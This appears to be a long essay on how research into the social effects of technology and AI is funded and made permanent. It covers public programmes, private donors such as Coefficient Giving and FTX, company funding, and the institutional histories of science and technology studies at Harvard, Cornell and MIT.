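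In a 2003 law, Congress tried to correct the genome programme's separation of social research from science by directing nanotechnology centres to integrate the two "insofar as possible" and to involve the public. A congressional aide told Bennett and Sarewitz that this was "common sense", but the politics were more haphazard. One Democratic representative secured the language on public participation in exchange for supporting the bill. Another member's concerns led Congress to ask for research on whether nanotechnology could help produce AI that exceeds human capacity. Senate staff pushed for a national centre partly because they thought the University of South Carolina, in a senior senator's home state, could win it.

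Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara won the two large centres in 2005, and South Carolina got a smaller project. Arizona State received $6.2 million for the first five years and $6.5 million for the next five, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*. *UCSB To Receive $6 Million Renewal Grant to Fund Center for Nanotechnology* reports almost $6.1 million for the Santa Barbara centre's second period, nearly 21% more than for its first. Together the two centres received about $24 million, roughly what the genome programme now spends in one year.

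Besides publishing, the Arizona State centre placed social scientists in laboratories and ran public dialogues and a winter school. The Santa Barbara centre also convened public deliberations, according to UC Santa Barbara's *A Distinguished Record of Accomplishment*. In *Research Network Emergence*, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2019) linked 292 publications to the Arizona centre by early 2013. They report that the centre produced just over 10% of the papers on nanotechnology's social issues and received 14% of the citations, and that its researchers had co-authors in 22 countries.

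These are respectable results for the money, but the citation figures need careful interpretation. Youtie and colleagues' dataset contains 1,760 papers. If all 292 of the centre's publications were among them, they would make up nearly 17% of the dataset and would have been cited slightly less than average. Youtie and colleagues did not exclude citations by the centre's own researchers, and two of the four authors had posts at Arizona State. The figures show that the centre built a network of scholars, but they can't show that nanotechnology developed differently as a result.

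### What happened inside the laboratories

Putting social scientists in laboratories was supposed to let them influence research while it was still easy to change, which would be a practical response to the Collingridge dilemma. In *Caring for nanotechnology?*, Viseu (2015) describes her three years as the in-house social scientist at Cornell University's nanotechnology facility and its national network. She argues that her role was to observe the technology without disturbing it, and that this made the arrangement "designed to fail".

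Viseu traces the problem partly to the aims of the initiative's planners, two of whom had written in 2001 that social scientists might help reduce "the possibility of debilitating public controversies". She also points to unequal power, numbers and funding. At a synthetic biology centre, the anthropologist Paul Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett found that they were the only participants wholly dependent on the centre's money. Their attempt to collaborate with the scientists as equals ended with Rabinow's dismissal.

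Viseu's evidence is mainly her own experience, although she says that researchers in similar jobs told her similar stories. Such failures are seldom published, so the published record probably makes these placements look better than they are. The difficulty is also plausible, because a junior social scientist who relies on a laboratory for her salary and for access to the people she studies has a lot to lose by telling it to stop something.

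In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), David Guston, who directed the Arizona centre, answered the charge of complicity. By "anticipatory governance" he means building society's ability to manage a technology while that is still possible, through foresight, public engagement and work inside laboratories. He concedes that this won't fully solve the problem of governing technology, but argues that it brings in people who previously had no say and can push science towards more humane ends. The claim is modest and reasonable, but it would be more convincing with examples of laboratories that abandoned a line of work because of what a social scientist told them.

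NSF funding for both centres ended by August 2016. Some of the Arizona work continued in a permanent school at the university, and an international society for the study of nanotechnology changed its name to cover other emerging technologies. The National Nanotechnology Initiative has since acknowledged that it could do more on the social aspects of responsible development, beyond health and environmental safety.

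### A permanent institute in Karlsruhe

Public support for this kind of research has lasted longer in Germany. The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe studies the consequences of new technologies and the choices they create. It grew out of a systems analysis group at the city's nuclear research centre and took its present name in 1995. Since 2009 it has been part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which combines a state university with a national research centre in the Helmholtz Association. The federal government pays 90% of the association's core funding, and the German states pay the rest.

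ITAS also has a client in Behn's sense. Since 1990 it and its predecessor have run the German parliament's technology assessment office, under contracts that come up for renewal every five years. A parliamentary committee decides what the office should study. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the office published a study of language models and their possible effects. Because the office already employed analysts, it could start at once, without writing the grant proposal an academic would have needed.

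Steady funding does not remove every pressure that grants create. ITAS receives core funding but also competes for outside projects, and experts periodically evaluate the Helmholtz programmes it belongs to. Researchers at a permanent institute may still have temporary jobs, since German law generally lets universities employ them on fixed-term contracts for up to six years before the doctorate and another six after it. Parliament's questions also tend to concern decisions it may face soon, so research on a date as distant as 2070 would have to come from the institute's other work.

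The United States once had something similar in the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from the early 1970s. Bennett and Sarewitz think its influence on decisions was diluted, but that it was at least clear whom its studies were for. Congress was its only client and main source of money, so the office closed when Congress stopped funding it in 1995. If the German parliament ended its contract with ITAS, the institute would lose an important role but would still have its place in a university and a national research organisation. This probably explains some of its durability. The survival of one institute doesn't show whether the arrangement would work in other countries, or whether secure funding has improved the institute's research.

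### Public money for research on AI, and the position in 2026

Governments have mostly funded research on AI's social effects through competitions and temporary centres. The US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 called for research on ethical and social issues but reserved no fixed share of the budget for it. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology awarded $20 million to a new institute for trustworthy AI in law and society, led by the University of Maryland. In spring 2025 NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants that no longer matched its priorities, and it listed misinformation among the affected subjects.

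Copying the genome programme would achieve less for AI, because companies pay for most of the development of advanced systems. Five per cent of a public AI research budget would be small compared with what those companies spend, and it would give researchers no right to enter their laboratories. A levy on companies could raise more, but it would recreate the genome programme's problem if the companies had any say in who received the money.

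Britain has relied on fixed-term programmes too. In 2023 its public research funder gave £31 million to a consortium on responsible AI led by the University of Southampton. In 2024 the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI's risks. Both sums are large compared with the funding for the nanotechnology centres, but neither programme creates permanent academic posts.

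The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme, which ended in 2020, had a section on science and society. Its successor, Horizon Europe, has no equivalent. Researchers who study AI's effects can apply to its calls on democracy and society or join a technical project that needs a social scientist. Those who join a technical project are in much the same position as Viseu at Cornell.

The American genome programme has survived so far, although its budget depends on NIH's. Hutter (2026) reports in *Director's Update* that the White House requested $27.9 billion for NIH in the 2026 fiscal year and that Congress provided $47.5 billion. For 2027, the White House has requested $620 million for the genome institute, 6.5% less than the $663.2 million it received in 2026. A legal minimum of 5% for social research keeps it from being cut before the science, but not from shrinking when the whole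 budget falls.

The institute still intends to fund the work, and in June 2026 NHGRI (2026) posted a forecast of its next call for proposals. But it has lost its communications staff and has been unable to update its website, so it has had trouble telling researchers what it wants. Its advisers said it was essential to tell researchers that the institute still valued their work and still had money for it. They also asked for help in finding trainees jobs that did not depend on federal funding.

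## Gifts from donors, foundations and companies

Private donors have paid for much of the recent research on long-term technology governance. A donor can fund a subject that grant reviewers would turn down, and doesn't have to defend the choice to a legislature. But the researchers then depend on the donor remaining able and willing to fund them until the work is finished.

### From an offer to a research post

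Suppose a donor hears about mirror bacteria and offers to pay for Brandt's project. The gift would go to the university, not to her, so the development office (the staff who raise private money) would negotiate it. They would check where the money came from and agree with the donor on what the university may spend it on and when each instalment will arrive.

The purpose of a gift is hard to define well. If the agreement restricts the gift to mirror bacteria, the department can't spend it on something else, but Brandt can't move to AI either if biologists abandon the idea. If it mentions only "the future of technology", the university could one day use the money to hire someone with no interest in her subject. The University of Oxford holds many restricted gifts on trust, and its governing Council, as trustee, remains responsible for them after the people who negotiated the terms have left.

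The development office may also ask the donor to add money for overhead. The host faculty then advertises the posts, usually on contracts that last no longer than the gift. When the money runs out, the researchers leave unless the donor renews the gift or someone else pays their salaries.

Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) describes a grant with fairly typical terms. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended £4.25 million over four years for a programme in technical AI governance. The money supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics, so none of it creates a permanent post. The grant dates from March 2025, so a student who started a doctorate in late 2026 might need other funding to finish.

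A funder can also give part of the money through a separate charity. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2.395 million for the running costs of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and paid them through both the university and a charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. A charity can often spend money without waiting for a university's administration, but it can't appoint anyone to an Oxford post.

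### Endowments and gifts that run out

A university can spend a gift over a few years, or invest it as an endowment and use only part of the returns. Oxford's endowment fund pays out 4.25% of its average value over the previous 20 quarters, and the payout can't fall below the previous year's. A bad year on the markets therefore shouldn't force sudden redundancies. Oxford keeps money it expects to spend sooner in a separate, steadier account.

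Suppose a donor gives £10 million, and a researcher costs £75,000 a year, made up of £58,000 in salary and £17,000 in pension contributions and payroll tax. These figures are illustrative and leave out overhead. The number of researchers that an endowment can support is:

researchers = gift × payout rate ÷ annual cost of a researcher

This gives £10,000,000 × 0.0425 ÷ £75,000, or about 5.7. If the university spends the gift instead, it can divide the £10 million by the number of years and then by £75,000:

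| Use of the £10 million | Money each year | Researchers | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend it over 5 years | £2,000,000 | 26.7 | 5 years |
| Spend it over 10 years | £1,000,000 | 13.3 | 10 years |
| Spend it over 20 years | £500,000 | 6.7 | 20 years |
| Endow it | £425,000 | 5.7 | Indefinitely |

The table assumes that investment growth keeps pace with pay, both for the endowment and for money waiting to be spent. Oxford aims for its endowment to grow by an average of 5% a year above inflation, which would leave a small surplus after the payout. If the fund does worse than that for long, it will support fewer people.

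Spending the gift over 20 years pays for only one more researcher than endowing it, and leaves nothing afterwards. Spending it over five years pays for almost five times as many researchers as endowing it. The endowment takes about 23.5 years (1 ÷ 0.0425) to pay for as much research in total as spending the whole gift. A donor who thinks governments will make the important decisions about AI by 2031 should spend the money now, while one who wants a university still to be studying the subject in 2060 should endow it.

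Endowing the whole Future of Humanity Institute would have taken about £71 million, because its 40 or so staff would have cost £3 million a year at £75,000 each. As an endowment, Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million would have supported seven or eight of them.

### James Martin's gift

In June 2005 the computer scientist James Martin gave Oxford £60 million ($100 million) for an interdisciplinary research school. *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) reports that Martin thought university researchers had become too specialised and wanted them to think imaginatively about threats and opportunities such as global warming and shorter working hours. A press officer called the school "a virtual school in a way" because it had no real central building.

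Oxford Martin School's *Challenge success* describes the 2005 gift as an endowment. At Oxford's current payout rate, £60 million would produce £2.55 million a year, enough for 34 researchers at £75,000 each. The school had to spread its money much more thinly, funding 45 teams in its first ten years, according to *Ideas into Action* (Scott and Stewart, 2015), which also lists when the school started and stopped funding each programme. Of the ten programmes that began in 2005, the school had stopped funding six by the end of 2012. One of the six was the Future of Humanity Institute, although by then the school was funding a second programme under Bostrom on the impacts of future technology.

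The school did this deliberately. Its director, Ian Goldin, described it as a "kickstarter" for new research that other funders could later take over. A committee made up mostly of the heads of Oxford's academic divisions oversaw the research money, so giving it did not let Martin choose the projects. The gift gave Oxford a permanent source of short-term funding, so a researcher who wanted to study extinction for 30 years would still have had to find another donor after the first few.

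Martin also used his money to attract more. In 2009 he offered another $50 million if other donors would match it. Newman (2010), in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it*, reports that 30 donors, including the financier George Soros, gave at least $1 million each within a year. The money paid for 19 new projects, on subjects as varied as vaccine design and the future of cities. Scott and Stewart write that the school's £50 million of spending up to 2015 helped researchers raise a further £184 million, but their figure of "268% leverage" is correct only if the £184 million includes the school's £50 million. Either way, other funders supplied most of the money, and they probably had their own views on how to spend it.

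Martin died in 2013, but the Oxford Martin School has continued. It had supported more than 100 programmes by its twentieth anniversary, according to its *20 Years of Impact* (2025).

### Stephen Schwarzman's gift

In 2019 Stephen Schwarzman, who runs the investment firm Blackstone, gave Oxford £150 million. The University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* calls the gift the university's largest single donation since the Renaissance. It created the Institute for Ethics in AI, but it also had to pay for a building to house seven humanities subjects, a library, a 500-seat concert hall and a smaller auditorium. Schwarzman's gifts had reached £185 million by the time the institute moved into the building.

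If Oxford had endowed the full £185 million at 4.25%, it could have supported about 105 researchers indefinitely. The announcement didn't include the institute's share, so readers can't calculate from it how many researchers the gift supports. Oxford also planned to raise more money for the centre's programmes, which suggests the original gift didn't cover them. A university has good reason to like such a gift because the concert hall will still be useful if interest in AI ethics fades.

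The Institute for Ethics in AI opened in 2021 as part of the philosophy faculty, which also hosted the Future of Humanity Institute. The ethics institute's stated mission includes AI safety and governance, but the projects it described when it moved were mostly about existing problems, such as the use of AI in social care and its effects on copyright. Philosophers there could study the long-term future of AI, but the gift doesn't require them to.

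### The size of Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest private funder of research on long-term risk. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who also set up the foundation Good Ventures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts its giving at $409 million in 2025, or 72% of the total of about $566 million from all the funders with figures for that year. For 2026, Manifund expects it to give about $1 billion out of $1.85 billion, or 54%.

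These totals are rough because they count some money twice, as funders give to one another, and because Coefficient's figure includes some work on other catastrophic risks. Researchers may have gained less choice than the fall in Coefficient's share suggests. Moskovitz is personally providing $29 million of the $63 million that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended in its main 2026 round. The second-largest funder in 2026 is expected to be the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and offers no way to apply for AI safety research funding.

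Funding was already concentrated in 2024. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which uses a narrower definition, estimates that Open Philanthropy provided $63.6 million of the $111.2 million that funders spent on AI safety that year, or 57%.

None of these totals separates universities from charities and companies, so they can't show exactly how much of the university research depends on Coefficient. Some grants have been large enough to create or transform a centre. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, more than twice what the two American nanotechnology centres together received over ten years.

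Coefficient is also looking for applicants in ordinary departments. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* describes a 2026 meeting where Coefficient and another funder, Schmidt Sciences, explained their grants to the university's professors. Schmidt Sciences was offering $300,000 to $1 million for methods of detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models. A computer scientist could apply without leaving their department, but the grant would be no use to Brandt.

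### The collapse of FTX

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund to support humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to spend $100 million to $1 billion in its first year, and by June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, counts more than $13 million for projects linked to universities, including grants of over $100,000 each to at least 20 researchers at places such as Princeton and Cambridge.

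FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Staff at the fund resigned the same day and warned that it would probably not honour its promises. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant from the fund. The money had not arrived when FTX collapsed. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source. He found none and left on 1 February. Cambridge had judged him qualified to study there but had not committed to funding him if his donor went bankrupt.

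Researchers who had received their money might have to return it, even if they had already spent it, because American bankruptcy law can allow creditors to recover payments made in the 90 days before a company files. Howcroft found one recipient who was trying to return more than $150,000. A lawyer told her that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him, but none had received a formal demand by April 2023.

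The fund was about nine months old when it closed, and only about a tenth of its early spending had gone to projects linked to universities, so the direct damage to university research was limited. A university could protect its researchers from another such collapse by waiting for the money to arrive before it hires or admits anyone, or by promising to cover a year's costs if a donor fails. Either step would burden the university, and waiting would also lose some of the speed that makes private money attractive.

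### Whether large donors shape the field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the best-known criticism of the field's dependence on a few rich people. In *Democratising Risk*, they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. Researchers who take this approach worry less about human extinction itself than about losing an enormous amount of future value. Cremer and Kemp object that it rests on ethical views most people don't hold, including longtermism, and that it suits the interests of elites who are themselves adding to the risk. By their count, Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on risks from AI by December 2021.

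Their evidence shows that the field's donors and many of its researchers think alike, but not that the donors caused this. Bostrom was writing about extinction long before Open Philanthropy existed, and Oxford claimed in its REF case study that his book helped persuade Open Philanthropy to fund AI safety. At least some of the influence therefore ran from researcher to donor.

A funder can change a field without changing anybody's mind. If it pays ten people who agree with it and none who disagree, those ten will train students and sit on hiring panels, while those who disagree will find other work. Twenty years later, the field will look as if it had reached a consensus. Donors therefore probably influence a field most by choosing whom to fund, and this influence is hard to detect by reading the papers they paid for.

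Researchers may also censor themselves. After releasing their paper in 2021, Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that people had argued over whether funders might stop supporting them and their institutions. They feared losing money, but did not report that a funder had punished them. A clearer case came in October 2026, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew the rest of a recommended grant because it found the recipient's public statements objectionable. That decision did not concern a research finding, but other applicants will have noticed it.

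Defenders of concentrated funding point out that somebody has to pay for a neglected subject before most people think it matters. A public vote or a large committee would probably have rejected research on AI and extinction in 2005. This is a good argument for having a few unusual donors, but a weaker one for relying on a single funder for more than half of a field's money.

Funders have also tried to limit conflicts of interest. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that, by default, it and Good Ventures would give away their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, to keep their policy grants independent of those companies' profits. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient's rule removes a financial motive but doesn't change which ideas it chooses to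 fund. Pooling does more to broaden the range of ideas funded, if the donors disagree with one another.

### Money from technology companies

Companies have paid for research on technology and society since at least 1964, when IBM funded Harvard's programme. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies financed a research council that boasted of spending more than $130 million on independent science. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the lawyers who helped to choose projects looked for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

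Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for ties to 14 large technology companies. They could establish the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of the companies. Among the 33 with known funding who had published on AI ethics, 19 (58%) had received one. Counting graduate funding and past jobs as well, 32 of the 33 had ties to the companies.

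The 58% figure is less worrying than it looks, because professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have taken company money than AI professors as a whole. Of all the AI professors with known funding, 48 out of 83 had taken it, which is also 58%. A single award from many years earlier also counted as much as a large current grant.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at the funding of papers instead of careers, using the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The company share is far below Abdalla and Abdalla's 52% because a professor who once won a company award may have written dozens of papers without company money. It is also a minimum, since some authors don't acknowledge their funders.

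About 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another and to cite recent work. This could mean that companies steer the field's attention, or that they choose good researchers and give them more computing power. The study doesn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded papers.

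### Funding ties and changed findings

Neither study shows that company money changed an academic's findings. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies intend to influence universities, and note that tobacco companies' motives became clear only when lawsuits forced them to release internal documents. Their most direct evidence about technology companies is a set of leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". But those scientists were employees whom Google could dismiss, and a professor with a Google grant has more freedom.

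A better test would compare how researchers' answers to the same question changed after they took a company's money with how answers changed among similar researchers who applied and were refused. That could work for a question such as whether a system discriminates against some of its users. It would be much harder for who should control AGI, because there is no agreed answer to measure bias against. In governance research, a company could get most of what it wants by paying for studies of voluntary standards and not for studies of bans.

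Companies and the academics they fund reply that the researchers keep control of what they publish. Facebook promised this control to the independent academics who would study its effect on elections. Conferences publish statements about their sponsors, and some academics argue that peer review would catch biased work. Abdalla and Abdalla answer that medical journals also had peer review, yet health researchers still came to regard tobacco money as unacceptable. They would prefer to cut most financial ties between companies and the academics who study them. That would remove the conflict of interest but leave AI governance researchers more dependent on governments and a few philanthropists.

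### The Ellison Institute

Independence from a donor also matters when the donor loses interest. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, planned to spend £10 billion over a decade on the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research institute he controls in Oxford. Cherwell's *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative* reports that he has committed only £2 billion so far. He cut the institute's 10 to 20 projects to a handful, dropping pandemic preparedness among other work. The institute's president, John Bell, left after clashing with him over the smaller plan.

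The institute replied that its recent investments showed its commitment to Oxford, and the university said their alliance "continues with real momentum". Oxford still receives £20 million a year from the institute, along with a single payment of £30 million for scholarships. The pandemic programmes had no such agreement to protect them because they belonged to Ellison's own institute, so he could stop paying for them.

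## How temporary programmes become departments, or fail to

A donor can start a research programme within months, but the programme outlasts the donor's funding only if the university takes over the cost and creates permanent posts. Harvard's Program on Technology and Society began in 1964 with plenty of money and a Supreme Court justice among its advisers, but closed after eight years. Cornell's programme began in 1969 with undergraduate courses and is now a department.

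### Harvard's Program on Technology and Society

The idea came partly from IBM's own staff. In *Imagining the future through revisiting the past* (2021), Shanley describes how some of the company's scientists and engineers asked Columbia University in 1962 to host a monthly seminar on technology and social change, because they wanted the people who built computers to talk to social scientists. Members never agreed on what "technology" or "social change" meant, which made it hard to settle on how to study them, but the seminar published its proceedings and built a network. Shanley thinks one member, IBM's director of education Charles DeCarlo, probably had a central part in the company's decision to pay for a full programme at Harvard.

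IBM first offered to fund a study of how automation affects employment. Harvard rejected this as too narrow and accepted once the subject had become automation and society, according to the programme's director, Emmanuel Mesthene, in The Harvard Crimson's *Technology Makes Us 'Individuals'*. IBM then gave $5 million over ten years. Hertzberg's *IBM Gives Harvard $5 Million Grant For Study of Effects of Automation* lists the likely topics, including methods of forecasting technology, changes in the skills jobs require, and international competition.

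A ten-member faculty committee, at least five of them deans, ran the programme. Hertzberg reported in the Harvard Crimson in 1965 that a second committee of 29 men would advise the programme, including Justice Arthur Goldberg, a senator, two national union leaders and managers from Xerox and Lockheed. The plan provided for research by professors, postdoctoral scholars and doctoral students, and for seminars in the graduate schools. Hertzberg mentions no degree or permanent posts.

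The programme was influential while it lasted. Its publications became required reading at more than 200 colleges, and it sent thousands of copies of its annual reports to government offices and companies. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who led the campaign for what became the Office of Technology Assessment, sat on its steering committee.

After four years the group reported that technology had given most Americans more choice and a stronger sense of their own worth than people had ever had. Mesthene argued that, as far as anyone knew, no 18th-century factory worker had felt the sense of individual worth behind the demands that people in poor city districts were then making. He also warned that government would depend more and more on technical experts, whom citizens would struggle to hold to account.

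Mesthene said IBM never interfered and helped with research only when the group asked. He depended on IBM's grant, so he isn't an impartial source, but there is no evidence that he was wrong. The group's conclusion was very favourable to computer companies, but this may be simply because the people Harvard chose already thought that way.

Harvard closed the programme in 1972, two years early. Cutcliffe (2001), in *The Historical Emergence of STS as an Academic Field*, mainly blames "bureaucratic infighting", but doesn't say who fought or over what. Shanley, who visited eight American archives while researching this period, calls the reasons for the closure "largely speculative".

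There are two other possible explanations for Harvard's decision. The New York Review of Books attacked the programme as an example of research with no theory of society and no clear idea of what a better society would look like. Critics had also become much more hostile to technology by 1972, because of Vietnam, pollution and nuclear power, so the programme's optimism may have lost it supporters. Neither explanation comes with evidence that it influenced the decision.

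I think the programme's structure is a more plausible weakness than its opinions, and this fits Cutcliffe's account. Several schools shared the programme, so their deans could quarrel over it, and each dean had his own school to look after first. If the programme closed, no professor would have lost a job and no student would have lost a degree.

### Cornell's undergraduate courses

Franklin Long, a chemist and the main founder of Cornell's programme, called Harvard's an "interesting and promising experiment" and said that Cornell and others had tried to learn from its difficulties. Long started Cornell's programme in 1969 with two other scientists and a philosopher. Cutcliffe describes it as partly a response to campus unrest. Students wanted courses that dealt with the world's problems, and no single department offered them.

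Social scientists showed little interest at first. Jasanoff, who joined the programme in 1978, recalls in *The Floating Ampersand* (2016) that the founders hired Dorothy Nelkin to investigate questions they had no time for. Nelkin had never studied for a doctorate, so a faculty that insisted on the usual credentials would not have hired her. She became known for case studies of public disputes, such as where to put nuclear waste and whether cars should have air bags, and ended her career as a distinguished professor of sociology at New York University.

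Cornell took 22 years to turn the programme into a department. In 1989 the chair of sociology helped with a search for a senior professor of STS. The search failed, and the sociology department took no part in the next one. Cornell then hired the sociologist Trevor Pinch, but the sociology department initially refused to give him a joint appointment. In 1991 the university merged the programme with another in the history and philosophy of science and technology to form a department. Several of its members had already won a large training grant together from the National Science Foundation, which Jasanoff says provided the impetus.

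The new colleagues had little in common at first. Some of the historians and philosophers disliked the political connotations of "science, technology and society", so the department called itself "science and technology studies". Jasanoff writes that a shared subject held its members together more than any shared method. They then had to agree on a core curriculum for doctoral students, which meant deciding what someone trained in the field should know.

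### Students as a reason for permanent posts

Teaching gives a university a reason to keep funding a programme after its grant ends. If 200 students take a course each year, somebody has to teach it, and a dean can use that to justify a permanent post without judging the research.

Several American programmes that began with temporary money have survived. The Mellon Foundation's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (1977) records a grant of $1 million over four years to start a programme at MIT. More than four decades later, MIT's *Program in Science, Technology, and Society* (2021) reports that the programme had 640 undergraduate enrolments in 2020–21, almost 150% more than the year before. The students came from nearly every department outside the humanities and social sciences. Such a large increase in a pandemic year may not last, but a university would find it hard to close a unit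 that teaches so many of its engineering students.

Demand for doctoral places doesn't create posts in the same way. MIT's *Program in Science, Technology, and Society* (2020) reports a record 201 applications for that September. The programme made offers to 2.5% of applicants, about five people, and left one place empty when somebody declined. Doctoral students usually cost a university like MIT money, while undergraduates bring money in.

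A programme that has students can still wait decades for the right to hire its own faculty. Wesleyan University in Connecticut founded a College of Science in Society in 1975 with five years of outside support, according to the university's *A History of STS at Wesleyan*. From 1980 it was a programme whose professors held joint appointments with other units. It became a college that appoints its own faculty only with its latest change, which the university announced in *Renamed College of Science and Technology Studies Aligns with Growth* (2024).

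Students can also lose interest. In an essay quoted by Shanley, Jasanoff wrote that many of the first courses "ran out of steam" by the late 1980s because they lacked rigour, relevance or coherence. The field recovered, and in 2001 Cutcliffe counted nearly 100 full programmes in the United States and perhaps half as many in Europe.

Harvard has kept its second attempt small. Jasanoff moved there in 1998 and started a new programme in 2002. Its weekly talks drew people from across the university and student demand grew, but by 2016 senior administrators had refused to approve doctoral training or dedicated posts. She thinks they saw that plenty of people at Harvard already worked on science and society, and saw no reason to pay for more in a subject that wasn't a discipline. The unit is still a programme within the Kennedy School, whose *STS Circle* lists weekly talks for autumn 2026.

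### Frickel and Gross on how new fields take hold

The best-known sociological attempt to explain why some new fields succeed and others don't is *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005). Frickel and Gross compare new fields to social movements such as the campaign for civil rights. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme that other scholars resist. Such a movement lasts for a limited time, then either disappears or becomes a school of thought, a subfield or a discipline.

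Frickel and Gross make four claims:

- A movement is more likely to start when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main intellectual tendencies of their day.
- It is more likely to succeed when it can get key resources, such as research money, jobs and prestige.
- It is more likely to succeed when its members have regular contact with possible recruits, in places such as laboratories, conferences and departments.
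- It has to present its ideas in a way that matters to people already working in the field.

Cornell fits these claims fairly well. Long and the physicist Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate whose prestige helped the effort, were famous scientists worried about the arms race. The programme met possible recruits every week in its courses, and the training grant later helped it produce scholars of its own. It also changed its name to suit the historians and philosophers. The first claim fits least well, since Long and Bethe objected to governments' use of physics rather than to the way physicists worked.

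Harvard's programme of 1964 had more money and status than Cornell's, but the deans who ran it were content with their own disciplines and, to judge by the reports, with technology too. A contented committee can produce good books, but it has little reason to press for a new kind of professor. The programme also reached readers through publications that other colleges assigned to their students, so many of the people it inspired would have built their careers elsewhere.

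### Futures studies

Few universities created departments for futures studies, the systematic study of possible futures, even though it grew up in the same decades as STS and asked questions closer to those of long-term technology governance. It also had important backers, including the Swedish government, which set up a Secretariat for Future Studies in the 1970s. The University of Houston system has offered a master's degree in the field since the 1970s, and the University of Hawaii has taught it inside its political science department.

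The methods of futures studies did much better than its departments. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) traces foresight, or working through several plausible futures, to futures studies, technology assessment and corporate strategic planning. Planners still use scenarios, detailed stories about how events might unfold, to help organisations question fixed ways of thinking. A company can hire a consultant to do this even if no university employs a professor of futures studies.

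On Frickel and Gross's account, futures researchers had resources and recruits, but many of these were outside universities. They also had trouble presenting their work to other academics. A scenario can be useful even if nothing in it happens, so a hiring committee can't easily tell a good one from a bad one. STS scholars wrote about past disputes, and a sceptical historian could check their sources.

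This explanation is plausible, but the theory makes such explanations too easy to find, because one can nearly always point to a resource that a failed field lacked. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), an essay on the social science blog Understanding Society, objects that Frickel and Gross offer some generalisations about helpful conditions rather than a general theory, and say little about how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes. Jasanoff, who built programmes at two universities, found no reliable formula.

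Frickel accepts part of this. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), he says that case studies can't show how movements work in general, and he would like to see comparisons across disciplines and countries. He also suspects that new fields come in waves. Social psychology and criminology emerged in the 1930s, and universities began to offer degrees in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. If he is right, Cornell's founders benefited from starting when universities were already adding new subjects.

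### How the questions changed

STS scholars asked different questions once they had departments. Cutcliffe describes the early courses as highly critical and anti-establishment. Scientists and engineers often taught them to show their own students what technology was doing to society. The first volume of case studies Nelkin edited, in 1979, covered nuclear waste, vinyl chloride in workplaces, and research on fetuses. Of the chapters Jasanoff lists, only one was more about science than technology.

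In Britain and France, scholars were studying how scientists come to accept something as a fact. Sociologists at Edinburgh examined rival groups of scientists, and Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar studied a laboratory as an anthropologist might study a village. By the early 1990s this approach was shaping American graduate programmes. Earlier American scholars studying nuclear waste would typically have asked who would bear the risk and who had the power to decide, while later ones might ask how engineers had come to agree that a burial site was safe.

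Shanley sees a loss in this, because the scientists, engineers and business people who had started the conversation about technology and society were no longer part of it by the 1990s. The near-absence of STS research on nanotechnology in that decade supports this view, since the founders of the 1960s programmes would have wanted to discuss such an emerging technology early. Some scientists also became hostile. In 1994 Paul Gross and Norman Levitt published *Higher Superstition*, which attacked STS scholars who seemed to deny that science describes an objective reality.

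STS arguably became more rigorous, because its early work often assumed its conclusion. Jasanoff says the early work retold a familiar story in which power and profit corrupt pure science. Cutcliffe calls the early picture simplistic and thinks the later one is much more sophisticated. The newer methods are also useful for long-term governance. When particular people use particular evidence to forecast that AI will replace most workers by a certain date, STS scholars are trained to examine how that forecast came to be believed.

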